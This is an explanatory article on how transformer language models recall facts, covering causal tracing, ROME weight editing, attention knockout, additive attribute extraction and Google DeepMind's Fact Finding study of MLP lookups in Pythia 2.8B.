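# How language models recall facts: attention knockout, the Fact Finding study and the case for storage in MLP layers

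## What did causal tracing show about stored facts, and what did it leave open?

Factual recall in language models is the process by which a trained network completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the right word, "Apple". The network produces the answer using only the prompt and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so the link between Beats Music and Apple must be in the weights somehow. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's output from its internal computations, want to know where in the weights such links are and how the network retrieves them.

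*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of where language models store facts. It concluded that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers, one of the two kinds of component in the network. The main evidence came from causal tracing, an experiment that damages a prompt and then repairs the computation one piece at a time. A fact can be split into three parts for this experiment: the subject (Beats Music), the relation (is owned by) and the attribute (Apple).

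### How a transformer passes information along

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, and each layer of the network adds two terms to it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for position *i* at layer *l* as

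$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term *a* comes from the attention heads. Each head at position *i* takes a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the positions before it, transforms the sum with a matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The term *m* comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP takes only the vector at position *i*, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Information can therefore move between tokens only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the vector at the final token.

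In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-style models split "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so "le" is the last subject token and the first position at which the model has the whole name. The vector at "le" can't depend on the words that follow, so it is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the architect or the height. The vector at the final token, "downtown", can reflect what is being asked, but it starts with no information about the Space Needle and has to get all of it through attention. Any account of factual recall has to explain how the model combines the subject with the question.

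### Causal tracing on one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times. In the clean run, the researchers record the vector at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The model then usually fails to produce "Seattle". The last run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the researchers replace the vector at one position and layer with the one from the clean run and let the model finish. If the probability of "Seattle" rises back toward its clean-run level, restoring that single vector was enough to recover much of the answer.

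The numbers below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.80 |
| Noise on the subject | 0.10 |
| Noise, clean vector put back at "le", layer 15 | 0.50 |
| Noise, clean vector put back at "is", layer 15 | 0.12 |

The noise costs 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which Meng and colleagues call the total effect. The indirect effect of a state is the probability with that state put back minus the probability with noise alone:

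$$\text{IE} = P(\text{attribute} \mid \text{noise, state restored}) - P(\text{attribute} \mid \text{noise})$$

For the vector at "le", this is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, more than half of the drop caused by the noise. For the vector at "is", it is only 0.02. Repeating the last run for every position and layer gives a map of the states that can restore the answer. Real prompts can show a much larger drop than this example. In one from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

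### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts through GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the paper. Each of its 21,919 records contains a true fact, a false alternative, rewordings of the prompt, and prompts about similar subjects. They kept only facts that the model completed correctly, so the results describe only successful recall.

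On average, the clean model gave the right word a probability of 27.0%, and noise reduced this to about 8.5%. The paper reports an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the last subject token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. This surprised the field because that position comes before the relation and long before the prediction. A second group of effective states was at the final token in the last layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

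To see which component was responsible, the researchers restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the average probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the final token, where restoring ten attention outputs around layer 32 raised the average probability from about 8.5% to 16.5%.

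They then restored a clean vector at the last subject token again, but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values, so that later MLP layers could not respond to the change. Vectors from the lowest layers no longer recovered the answer, while vectors from higher layers kept most of their effect. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such gap. A clean vector from a low layer therefore still needs processing by the middle MLP layers to recover the answer, while one from a higher layer has already been through it.

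Individual prompts differ from these averages. When the researchers chose the best layer for each prompt separately, restoring one vector at the last subject token raised the probability to 19.5%. That is about 11 points above the noisy baseline, compared with 8.7 points at the best fixed layer. The decisive layer therefore varies from fact to fact, and sometimes the decisive token does too. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the model's answer about the Tokyo headquarters did not depend on "Electric", and for "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows".

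### How well the early site holds up

Meng and colleagues found the early site in the larger GPT-J and GPT-NeoX as well as in GPT-2 XL, though the larger models had more attention activity in the first layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tracing on LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and on two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. All four had an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by the MLP layers, and a late site dominated by attention. The early peak was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports that the early MLP layers dominate in LLaDA. Restoring their outputs alone gave a recovery score of 0.917, compared with 0.967 for the MLP outputs of all layers and 0.207 for those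 of the late layers.

The Qwen family is a partial exception. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and found that MLP layers had the larger effect in GPT and LLaMA models, as in earlier work, but that early attention layers did in Qwen-based models. Their checks gave conflicting results. Holding those attention outputs at their noisy values barely reduced the effect, whereas setting them to zero supported a large role for attention. Park and Jo also found that early attention contributed in Qwen2.5-7B, but only secondarily. Attention evidently does more at the early site in Qwen models than in GPT-2, but it is unsettled whether it does more than the MLP layers.

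A more serious worry is that the result depends on the use of noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 XL again with 145 pairs of prompts. Instead of adding noise, they swapped the subject for another of the same kind, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The clear MLP peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across different window sizes, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as the swap did. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that ordinary text never produces, but they don't call the original peak an illusion. They also found that restoring several layers together, as Meng and colleagues did, gives a sharper peak than restoring the layers one at a time and adding up the effects.

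Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. That is hard to reconcile with the fact being stored in a single fixed layer. It is less of a problem for the broader claim about a range of layers, which is all the averages supported.

### The storage hypothesis

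Meng and colleagues inferred a specific mechanism from the traces, which can be called the MLP-storage picture. In this picture, each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that encodes the subject and outputs one that encodes the subject's properties. These outputs add up in the residual stream at the last subject token, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any given fact equally well.

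A matrix can indeed act as a memory of this kind. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a set of course notes, give the standard construction. To store pairs of vectors, each a key *k* with its value *v*, one adds up their outer products:

$$M = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying *M* by one key returns exactly its value, because the other terms are zero. If the keys overlap, the matrix can hold more pairs, but with some error. In the MLP-storage account, the key represents the subject, the value represents what the model associates with it, and the second matrix of the MLP layer serves as *M*.

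Meng and colleagues tested the idea by editing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes that second matrix in a single middle layer so that, for example, the key for the Space Needle returns a value that makes the model answer "Paris". If the layer stores facts, the new answer should also appear when the prompt is reworded, and facts about other subjects should stay the same. Edits to GPT-2 XL did well by this standard on CounterFact. The new attribute became more probable than the old one on 96.4% of reworded prompts, and the correct attribute stayed ahead on 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before any edit. The edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm the tracing results, but Hase and colleagues later found that the tracing result for a given fact does not predict which layer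 is best to edit.

### Decisive states, weights and routes

Asking where a fact is stored combines three questions that need different experiments: which internal state is enough to restore an answer, which weights hold the association, and what route information takes to the final token.

Causal tracing directly measures only whether restoring a state is enough to restore the answer, and other states may also be important. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone restores the answer, but restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. A trace would therefore miss the head, even though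 the circuit cannot work without it.

The Space Needle example also shows that the lookup may not happen at layer 15, even though the effect peaks there. A vector from the clean run carries the results of all the layers below it, which processed the undamaged name, so the lookup could have happened as early as layer 5. Or the vector might only identify the Space Needle, with Seattle still to be retrieved. The test with frozen MLP outputs narrows the possibilities by showing that the middle MLP layers do necessary work at that position, but it doesn't show what that work is. They may retrieve "Seattle" along with other properties, or they may combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into one recognisable landmark so that a later component can retrieve its location.

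Causal tracing also leaves open whether the MLP weights store the fact, because it changes only activations. An MLP's output depends on its input vector as well as its matrices, so a large effect from restoring that output could mean that the matrices hold the fact, or that they passed on or reshaped something already present in the input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that interventions support claims about how a given change affects the output on the prompts tested, but do not identify a unique mechanism. Even so, Kowshik and Feucht's notes describe causal tracing as a way to "pinpoint the weights" behind a fact, and *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which proposes a method for more factual text generation, treats the localisation of recall in middle MLP modules as established by tracing. Evidence about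 weights has to come from changing them, as ROME does, or from working out what they compute.

A vector restored at "le" can influence every later layer at that position and every position to its right, but the trace records only the final change in probability, so it doesn't show the route the information took. The information might go straight from "le" to "downtown" or pass through "is" and "in", and it might move at layer 20 or layer 35. The attention peak at the final token suggests a late transfer but doesn't show where the information came from. For such cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, a variant in which the restored state can affect only one chosen downstream component. Geva and colleagues used a blunter method, attention knockout, which cuts connections between positions to find which ones the prediction depends on.

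## How does the requested attribute reach the end of the prompt?

For a model to complete the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", attention has to bring the necessary information to the last token, "by". Geva and colleagues proposed that this happens in three steps. First, in subject enrichment, early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at "Music". Attention then carries the relation, ownership, to "by". Finally, in attribute extraction, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to retrieve "Apple" from the vector at "Music".

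They tested this on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The prompts were CounterFact queries that the models completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

### Cutting attention to the final token

An attention head at "by" computes a score *s* for each position it can see, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{e^{\,s_c + M_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\,s_{c'} + M_{c'}}}$$

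The mask *M* is normally 0 for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, which keeps the model from reading ahead. Attention knockout also sets the entry for an earlier position to minus infinity, so the weight on that position becomes zero and the head gets no information from it. Geva and colleagues did this for all heads in a window of neighbouring layers (nine layers in GPT-2 XL, five in GPT-J) and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer. If the model gave "Apple" a probability of 0.50 and the knockout reduced it to 0.20, that would be a 60% drop. Moving the window through the network shows at which layers the answer depends on the blocked connection.

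Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the attribute's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens in earlier layers cut the probability by 35 to 45%. The relation therefore seems to reach the final token before the subject's information does, and this order held whether the prompt named the subject early or late. Blocking attention to the relation tokens at only one layer of GPT-2 XL had no clear effect, so the transfer probably takes several layers.

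They also blocked all the subject tokens except one. In GPT-2 XL, the prediction usually survived if only the last subject token was left, but lost 50 to 100% of its probability if only a different one was left. Much of the subject's information evidently goes from "Music" to "by" without passing through "is" or "owned".

The 60% figure overstates the subject's role because GPT models depend heavily on the first position in the prompt, whichever token is there, and the subject occupies it in "Beats Music is owned by". When the researchers left the first position visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. For the relation tokens in GPT-J, the drop across layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The peaks remained, so this check casts less doubt on the order of events than on the sizes of the drops.

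### What the subject vector contains

To see what information the vector at "Music" contains when the transfer happens, Geva and colleagues projected it onto the vocabulary by applying the operation that normally turns the last layer's vector into a prediction and reading off the highest-scoring tokens. For "iPod Classic" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Edition", "Series" and "Mini" at layer 25, and "iPod", "Bluetooth" and "Apple" by layer 35.

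They measured this build-up with the attributes rate. For each subject, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs, kept those that named the subject, and removed common words and short fragments. This left a set averaging about 1,150 tokens per subject in the GPT-2 XL sample. The attributes rate is the share of a vector's top 50 tokens that belong to this set. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rate at the other positions they checked. The embeddings alone can't account for this, since even the best of a subject's token embeddings scored only 19.3% on average in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

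The researchers then set the output of ten consecutive MLP layers to zero at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the early MLP layers cut the rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. They also found that a neuron in layer 20 that contributed strongly to the vector for Beats Music promotes the tokens "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS".

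Newer models show a similar build-up. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that MLP outputs at the subject favour that subject's attributes over another subject's. The same happened at words unrelated to the question. When "Computers are useful" came before "The capital of Germany is", the MLP outputs at "Computers" favoured words associated with computers. MLP layers therefore seem to enrich familiar words in general, rather than in response to factual questions. Attention may contribute more to enrichment in Qwen models, given the large early attention effects that Choe and colleagues reported.

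Kukreja and colleagues also point out that deleting a whole MLP output removes everything in it, not only the associations. This weakens the 88% result somewhat, because removing the output of ten layers could disrupt the vector in many ways. The result shows that enrichment needs the early MLP layers, but not that each of them looks up attributes.

### Getting "Apple" out

The vector at "Music" contains many attributes besides the requested one, so the model has to get the right one to "by". Geva and colleagues projected each attention layer's output at the final token onto the vocabulary and checked whether the top token was the model's answer. They called a match an extraction event. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of queries had one in at least one attention layer, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers. The GPT-J figures were 76.7% and 41%. Most extraction took place in the layers where blocking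 attention to the subject hurt predictions most. In GPT-2 XL, the rate for attention layers fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject tokens, and to 31.5% when they blocked attention to the other tokens.

To test whether "Apple" was already the top token at "Music" and attention merely copied it, the researchers looked up the answer's rank in the subject vector at each extraction event. The rank averaged 999.5, compared with 1 in the attention output. A few very large rank numbers can dominate an average, but attention clearly does more than copy the vector's top token.

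*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* also tested whether extraction needs the enriched subject vector. Feeding the attention heads of later layers subject vectors from early layers, before enrichment had finished, reduced the extraction rate by up to half. Doing the same with the vectors at the other positions had a weaker effect, which suggests that the relation tokens need little processing. Some of the extracting heads also appear to have subject-attribute mappings in their own weights, which complicates the case for storage in MLP layers.

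### Limits of the measurements

Knockout can miss information that moved earlier. If "by" had already received information about Beats Music at layer 10, blocking the connection at layer 30 would not remove it. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and say it is why they block several layers at once. They add that a connection is still critical if cutting it does damage, even if some information leaked earlier. This is a good defence of conclusions drawn from large drops, but not from small ones, since a connection may matter even if cutting it at one stage does little.

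Blocking a head's attention to "Music" removes information, but it also increases the head's weights on the remaining tokens, because attention weights add up to one. Some of the damage may come from this unusual mixture. Blocking the first position has a strong effect whatever its content, which makes this more plausible.

Projection onto the vocabulary is only approximate, especially in early layers, so the attributes rate might rise partly because the projection gets more accurate with depth. The researchers consider this unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the rate is low for the embeddings and still rises in the last few layers, where the approximation is better. The comparison between cancelling MLP layers and cancelling attention layers is less affected by this problem, because both measurements use the same projection at the same layer.

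A high attributes rate also doesn't mean the model has the right answer available. A token counts if it occurs in the Wikipedia passages, whether or not it is a true attribute of the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". If the requested attribute has an average rank of about 1,000, it is often missing from the top 50. The rate shows that many of the vector's top tokens are related to the subject. The patching experiment is better evidence that the model uses this information to answer.

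### Selection or addition?

Geva and colleagues describe the final token as a query that extracts the requested attribute from the subject vector. How could the relation do this? Leaving out normalisation, the contribution that head *h* carries from "Music" to "by" is

$$\alpha_h W_h x_{\text{Music}}$$

where *W* is the head's fixed matrix and *x* the vector at "Music". The words "is owned by" come after "Music", so they can change only the attention weight α, not *x* or *W*. For the relation to select "Apple" at this step, it has to make heads that extract owners attend to "Music" more, or make the other heads attend to it less.

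Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found little of this in Pythia 2.8B. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and calculated what each component adds to the logits, the scores the model converts into probabilities. They could do this because the final vector is a sum of component outputs and the step from that vector to the logits is nearly linear. They also split each attention head's contribution by the token it came from, which let them distinguish heads that read the subject from those that read the relation.

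In subject heads, the subject contributes at least ten times as much to the answer as the relation does. These heads tend to extract the same attributes regardless of the question. One in layer 22 attends to Michael Jordan's name and promotes "basketball" even when the question is about his country. Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote plausible answers of the right kind, largely regardless of the subject. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the strongest relation head promoted "soccer", "tennis", "football" and "cricket" more than "basketball". Mixed heads draw on both sources, and the MLP layers at the final token promote many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one. Excluding components that lowered the correct answer's logit, subject heads contributed 18% of that logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%.

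The correct answer can win this way even if most of the components prefer something else. Here is how it could work for Beats Music, with invented logits:

| Component | Apple | Google | headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| MLP layers | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Sum | 5.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The subject heads favour "headphones", and the relation heads and MLP layers favour "Google". "Apple" ranks highest because it gets substantial support from all four. If these three words were the only candidates, "Apple" would have a probability of about 85%.

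Chughtai and colleagues measured the same effect inside a single mixed head. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the head's contribution from the relation tokens slightly favored "games" over "basketball", by 1.08 to 1.03. Adding its contribution from the subject put "basketball" ahead, by 1.43 to 1.35.

The model's wrong guesses also fit the additive account. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", its top three tokens were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". "Paris" is weak evidence because it is so closely tied to "France". But for the prompt "Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of", "CBE", a British honour, ranked around 30th, which is hard to explain if the model extracts only universities. In a further test, removing the direct contribution of any one of the four groups increased the model's loss on all eight relations reported, by 11% to 714%.

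The extraction events in GPT-2 XL don't show whether the relation acts as a query that selects the attribute or whether separate heads' contributions add up to it, because an attention layer's output is a sum over heads. A subject head and a relation head in the same layer could together make "Apple" the top-ranked token without either one selecting it. Blocking the relation tokens would reduce the extraction rate in both cases, by removing either the query or part of the sum.

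Chughtai and colleagues did find some selection. A head in layer 17 attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or a city. But they found only a handful of such cases, all to do with countries. The study is limited mainly by its small handmade dataset and its focus on one model, and the researchers admit that the boundary around mixed heads is fuzzy. The results differed in Pythia 6.9B, where relation heads often favoured the correct answer while attending only to the relation tokens. The researchers suspected that earlier heads had copied facts about the subject to those tokens. They blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject in sport prompts, and the head they were studying no longer favoured the right sport, so some of the subject's information does travel through the relation tokens in that model.

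Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give stronger evidence for selection in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Changing the relation altered which heads read the last subject token far more than changing the year did. They then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, and removed only what those heads carried from the last subject token to the final token. The top answer changed in 52 to 67% of prompts, compared with 8 to 12% for randomly chosen heads with contributions of similar size. So in these models the relation strongly influences how the final token reads the subject, well beyond the few cases in Pythia 2.8B, but this doesn't show that each head extracts only the requested attribute.

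The same experiments also support addition. The year reaches the answer by two routes, through the subject vector and directly to the final token. When Niwa and colleagues allowed only one route at a time, the sum of the two gains was within 5% of the gain from both routes together in three of the models, and 7% below it in the fourth. On the direct route, the MLP layers at the final token turned the year into a preference for the right team. Freezing these layers' outputs removed almost all of the effect, so they can do more than promote every answer of the right kind. All the prompts put the year first and concerned facts that change over time, and simpler facts may work differently. Still, the two accounts are compatible, because the relation can influence which heads read the subject and the answer can still come from the sum of many partial contributions.

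Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted knockout to Mamba models, which replace attention with a running state. They again found a critical flow from the subject to the final token in the later-middle layers, but Mamba models depended on the relation tokens late in the network, whereas GPT-2 depended on them early. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads just before the answer. The probes distinguished five relations with about 90% accuracy in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, but with only about 65% when they were given just the part of the outputs that came from the last subject token. These results show that the relation can be read from the heads' outputs, but the model may not use it in the same way.

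## Can the lookup inside the MLP layers be reverse-engineered?

Geva and colleagues showed that early MLP layers fill the vector at the last subject token with attributes, but not how the weights turn a name into those attributes. Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, János Kramár and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind tried to work this out neuron by neuron in *Fact Finding* (2023), a sequence of five posts. They studied a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that did it well for many athletes.

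Each prompt opened with a solved example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The researchers started with several thousand athletes and kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The threshold was meant to exclude lucky guesses, because a model picking one of the three sports at random for unfamiliar athletes would still be right about a third of the time.

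### Why a name needs a lookup

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but this is no reason to think that someone called Michael Duncan did. A purely linear rule can't make this distinction. Suppose the rule gives each first name and each surname a score, adds the two, and counts any positive total as basketball. Then

$$s(\text{Michael Jordan}) + s(\text{Tim Duncan}) = s(\text{Michael Duncan}) + s(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

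because both sides add up the same four scores. If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too.

The model therefore needs something like a logical AND, which responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either alone. A single neuron can do this. If *m* is 1 when the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and *j* is 1 when the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise, then a neuron that computes *m* + *j* − 1 and replaces negative values with zero is active only for Michael Jordan.

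The researchers expected the model to use superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and using each neuron for many features. Using one neuron per athlete would be easy to understand but wasteful. Facts about people looked good for studying superposition because there are many of them and few can be inferred from a single token.

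### Cutting the model down to five MLP layers

The researchers worked backwards from the answer, replacing each component's direct contribution to the prediction with its contribution for an athlete in another sport. Only a few components mattered much. The most important was L16H20, head 20 in layer 16, which reads the vector at the last token of the name. The next five heads relied heavily on what L16H20 had written at that position.

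This let them replace everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear probe. They built the probe without any training, by multiplying L16H20's matrix by the model's output weights for "baseball", "basketball" and "football". It identified the right sport for 98% of the athletes.

When applied to earlier layers, the same probe was about 90% accurate by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. The example about Tiger Woods made little difference to its accuracy, and the name alone was nearly enough. Removing attention in layer 2 and all later layers also did only slight damage, but removing it in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. Evidently, the first two layers combine the parts of the name, and MLP layers 2 to 6 do most of the lookup.

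| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model, on athletes selected for correct answers | 100% |
| Probe in place of layer 16 onwards | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2, read after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, read after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with MLP layer 1 also replaced by its average | 81% |

For athletes whose names have two tokens, the input to the lookup is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. A linear rule fails to separate Michael Duncan from Michael Jordan on this kind of input.

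Google DeepMind's team called the output of the early MLP layers a multi-token embedding. These layers seem to do for a whole name what the embedding table does for a single token, producing a vector from which the person's attributes can be read linearly. This matches *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), which found that linear maps from the subject vector approximate the model's answers for most relations. One exception was company CEOs, where no linear method in the paper reproduced more than 6% of the answers, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

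The Google DeepMind researchers also used ordinary text to test whether early layers specialise in nearby tokens more generally. When they cut the context to the last five tokens, vectors in early layers changed less than those in later layers, but they did change, so the specialisation is only partial.

### Do single neurons recognise names?

The simplest theory was single-step detokenization, in which many neurons in layers 2 to 6 work in parallel. Each neuron detects combinations of name tokens and adds everything the model has stored about the matching athletes. The theory allows for superposition, because one neuron can serve several athletes and one athlete can depend on several neurons. Google DeepMind's Fact Finding study tested three of the theory's predictions, and all three failed.

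If the layers work side by side, cutting the connections between them should not hurt performance. The researchers replaced what each MLP layer passes to each later one with an average, leaving its direct connection to the readout intact. Performance fell significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. Some of this drop could occur even if the layers do work side by side, since layer 2 might always change the name vectors in the same way and later layers might depend on that change.

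The theory also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete, because the model has to recognise the same name each time. The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model completed correctly, including his college state, his shirt number and the film *Space Jam*. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and recorded the effect on each answer. Neurons that mattered for one fact were hardly more likely to matter for another. Only the effects on his draft year, 1984, and an Olympic year, 1992, were moderately correlated. The test covered only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is changed, but the result was far from the theory's strong prediction.

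The last test asked whether the neurons that feed L16H20 combine the names themselves. It used a quantity called the non-linear excess, computed from a neuron's average activation on four groups of names:

$$\text{excess} = E[\text{Michael Jordan}] - E[\text{other Jordans}] - E[\text{other Michaels}] + E[\text{neither}]$$

Each name's separate contribution cancels out. The AND and OR rows below use the simplest possible activations. The linear neuron has a baseline of 1 and adds 2 for "Michael" and 3 for "Jordan".

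| Type of neuron | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Linear | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A neuron that performs the AND itself should create all of its excess through its own activation function. For neurons with a significant direct effect on L16H20, the median share created this way was only about 23%. Most of the excess was already in their input, so earlier layers must have begun combining the names. The researchers warned against relying too heavily on this experiment because it involved many subjective choices. Neurons that merely amplify an earlier result would also fail the test. Still, the result is consistent with the damage caused by cutting connections between layers.

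### Hashing, then looking up

The failure of single-step detokenization suggested that the lookup has an intermediate stage. In the hash-and-lookup theory, the first few layers scramble each name into a code that is nearly at right angles to every other name's code, even when the names share a token. Later layers then match each code to a sport. This solves the Michael Duncan problem because his code no longer resembles either basketball player's.

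The strong version of the hashing theory, in which hashing ignores what the names mean, is wrong. If it were right, a probe for sport would do no better than chance in the early layers and improve suddenly once the lookup began. Fact Finding trained probes on 80% of the athletes and tested them on the rest, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly, though a larger step between layers 4 and 5 hints at some specialisation. Pure hashing would also treat familiar and unfamiliar names alike, but the MLP outputs were larger for familiar names.

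A weaker version, in which early layers mostly scramble names but also retrieve some sport information, is much harder to test. In its favour, most MLP layers went 60 to 70% of the way to completely breaking the linear equation for the four names above. The residual stream vector was about 30% of the way there after layer 2 and 50% after layer 6. These results offer limited support, because the researchers expected even an MLP with random weights to scramble its input fairly well.

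The Fact Finding study found one neuron that looks like part of a lookup. When a baseball player is compared with another athlete, L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5) is more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised it to 0.559.

This neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal from earlier layers, because its input and output weights point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.456). But when the researchers removed that direction and two related ones from its input weights, it still ranked the baseball player higher 83% of the time. On Wikipedia text, the neuron also responded to text unrelated to baseball, including "External" in "External Links" and "goal" in "goalkeeping".

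### Is there anything to find?

After these failures, the Google DeepMind researchers argued that this kind of lookup may have no meaningful intermediate steps. They distinguished microfeatures, which pick out one example or a few closely related ones ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("first name is George"). In a pure memorisation task, past examples don't help with new ones, so knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't help predict Donovan Mitchell's. No macrofeature in the input can help with such a task, because if one did, the network could use it to generalise.

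The intermediate states must then be mixtures of microfeatures, such as

$$3 \times \text{is LeBron James} + 1 \times \text{is Aaron Judge} + \dots$$

One can describe any neuron this way by listing its activation for every name, but the list is another lookup table. The researchers concluded that the usual aim of interpretability, a diagram of simple operations on meaningful features, cannot be achieved for pure memorisation.

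The argument explains why shared concepts might be missing, but it doesn't show that the mechanism must be impossible to understand. A mechanism with one neuron per athlete would also use only microfeatures, and it would be easy to understand. We could also understand a computation organised as hash-and-lookup, even if the codes themselves had no meaning. Fact Finding leaves open the possibility of structure like hash-and-lookup, but identifies no efficient way to search for it.

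Recalling an athlete's sport is not pure memorisation either. A probe given only the embedding of the name's last token does better than an uninformed guess, and the name's cultural origin may offer further clues. The researchers call such tasks memorisation with rules of thumb, and expect them to involve some meaningful features alongside the memorised exceptions.

The dataset was also small for the network. The study covered 1,500 facts, while the five MLP layers have about 50,000 neurons and roughly 260 million weights. Recording which of three sports each athlete plays takes at most about 2,400 bits (1,500 × log₂ 3). Most of what those layers do is unrelated to these athletes' sports, so a pattern that is obvious across all the model's facts could be invisible in this sample. However, the team also trained small networks on pairs of integers with random labels, where they had all the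 data they wanted, and found those no easier to interpret.

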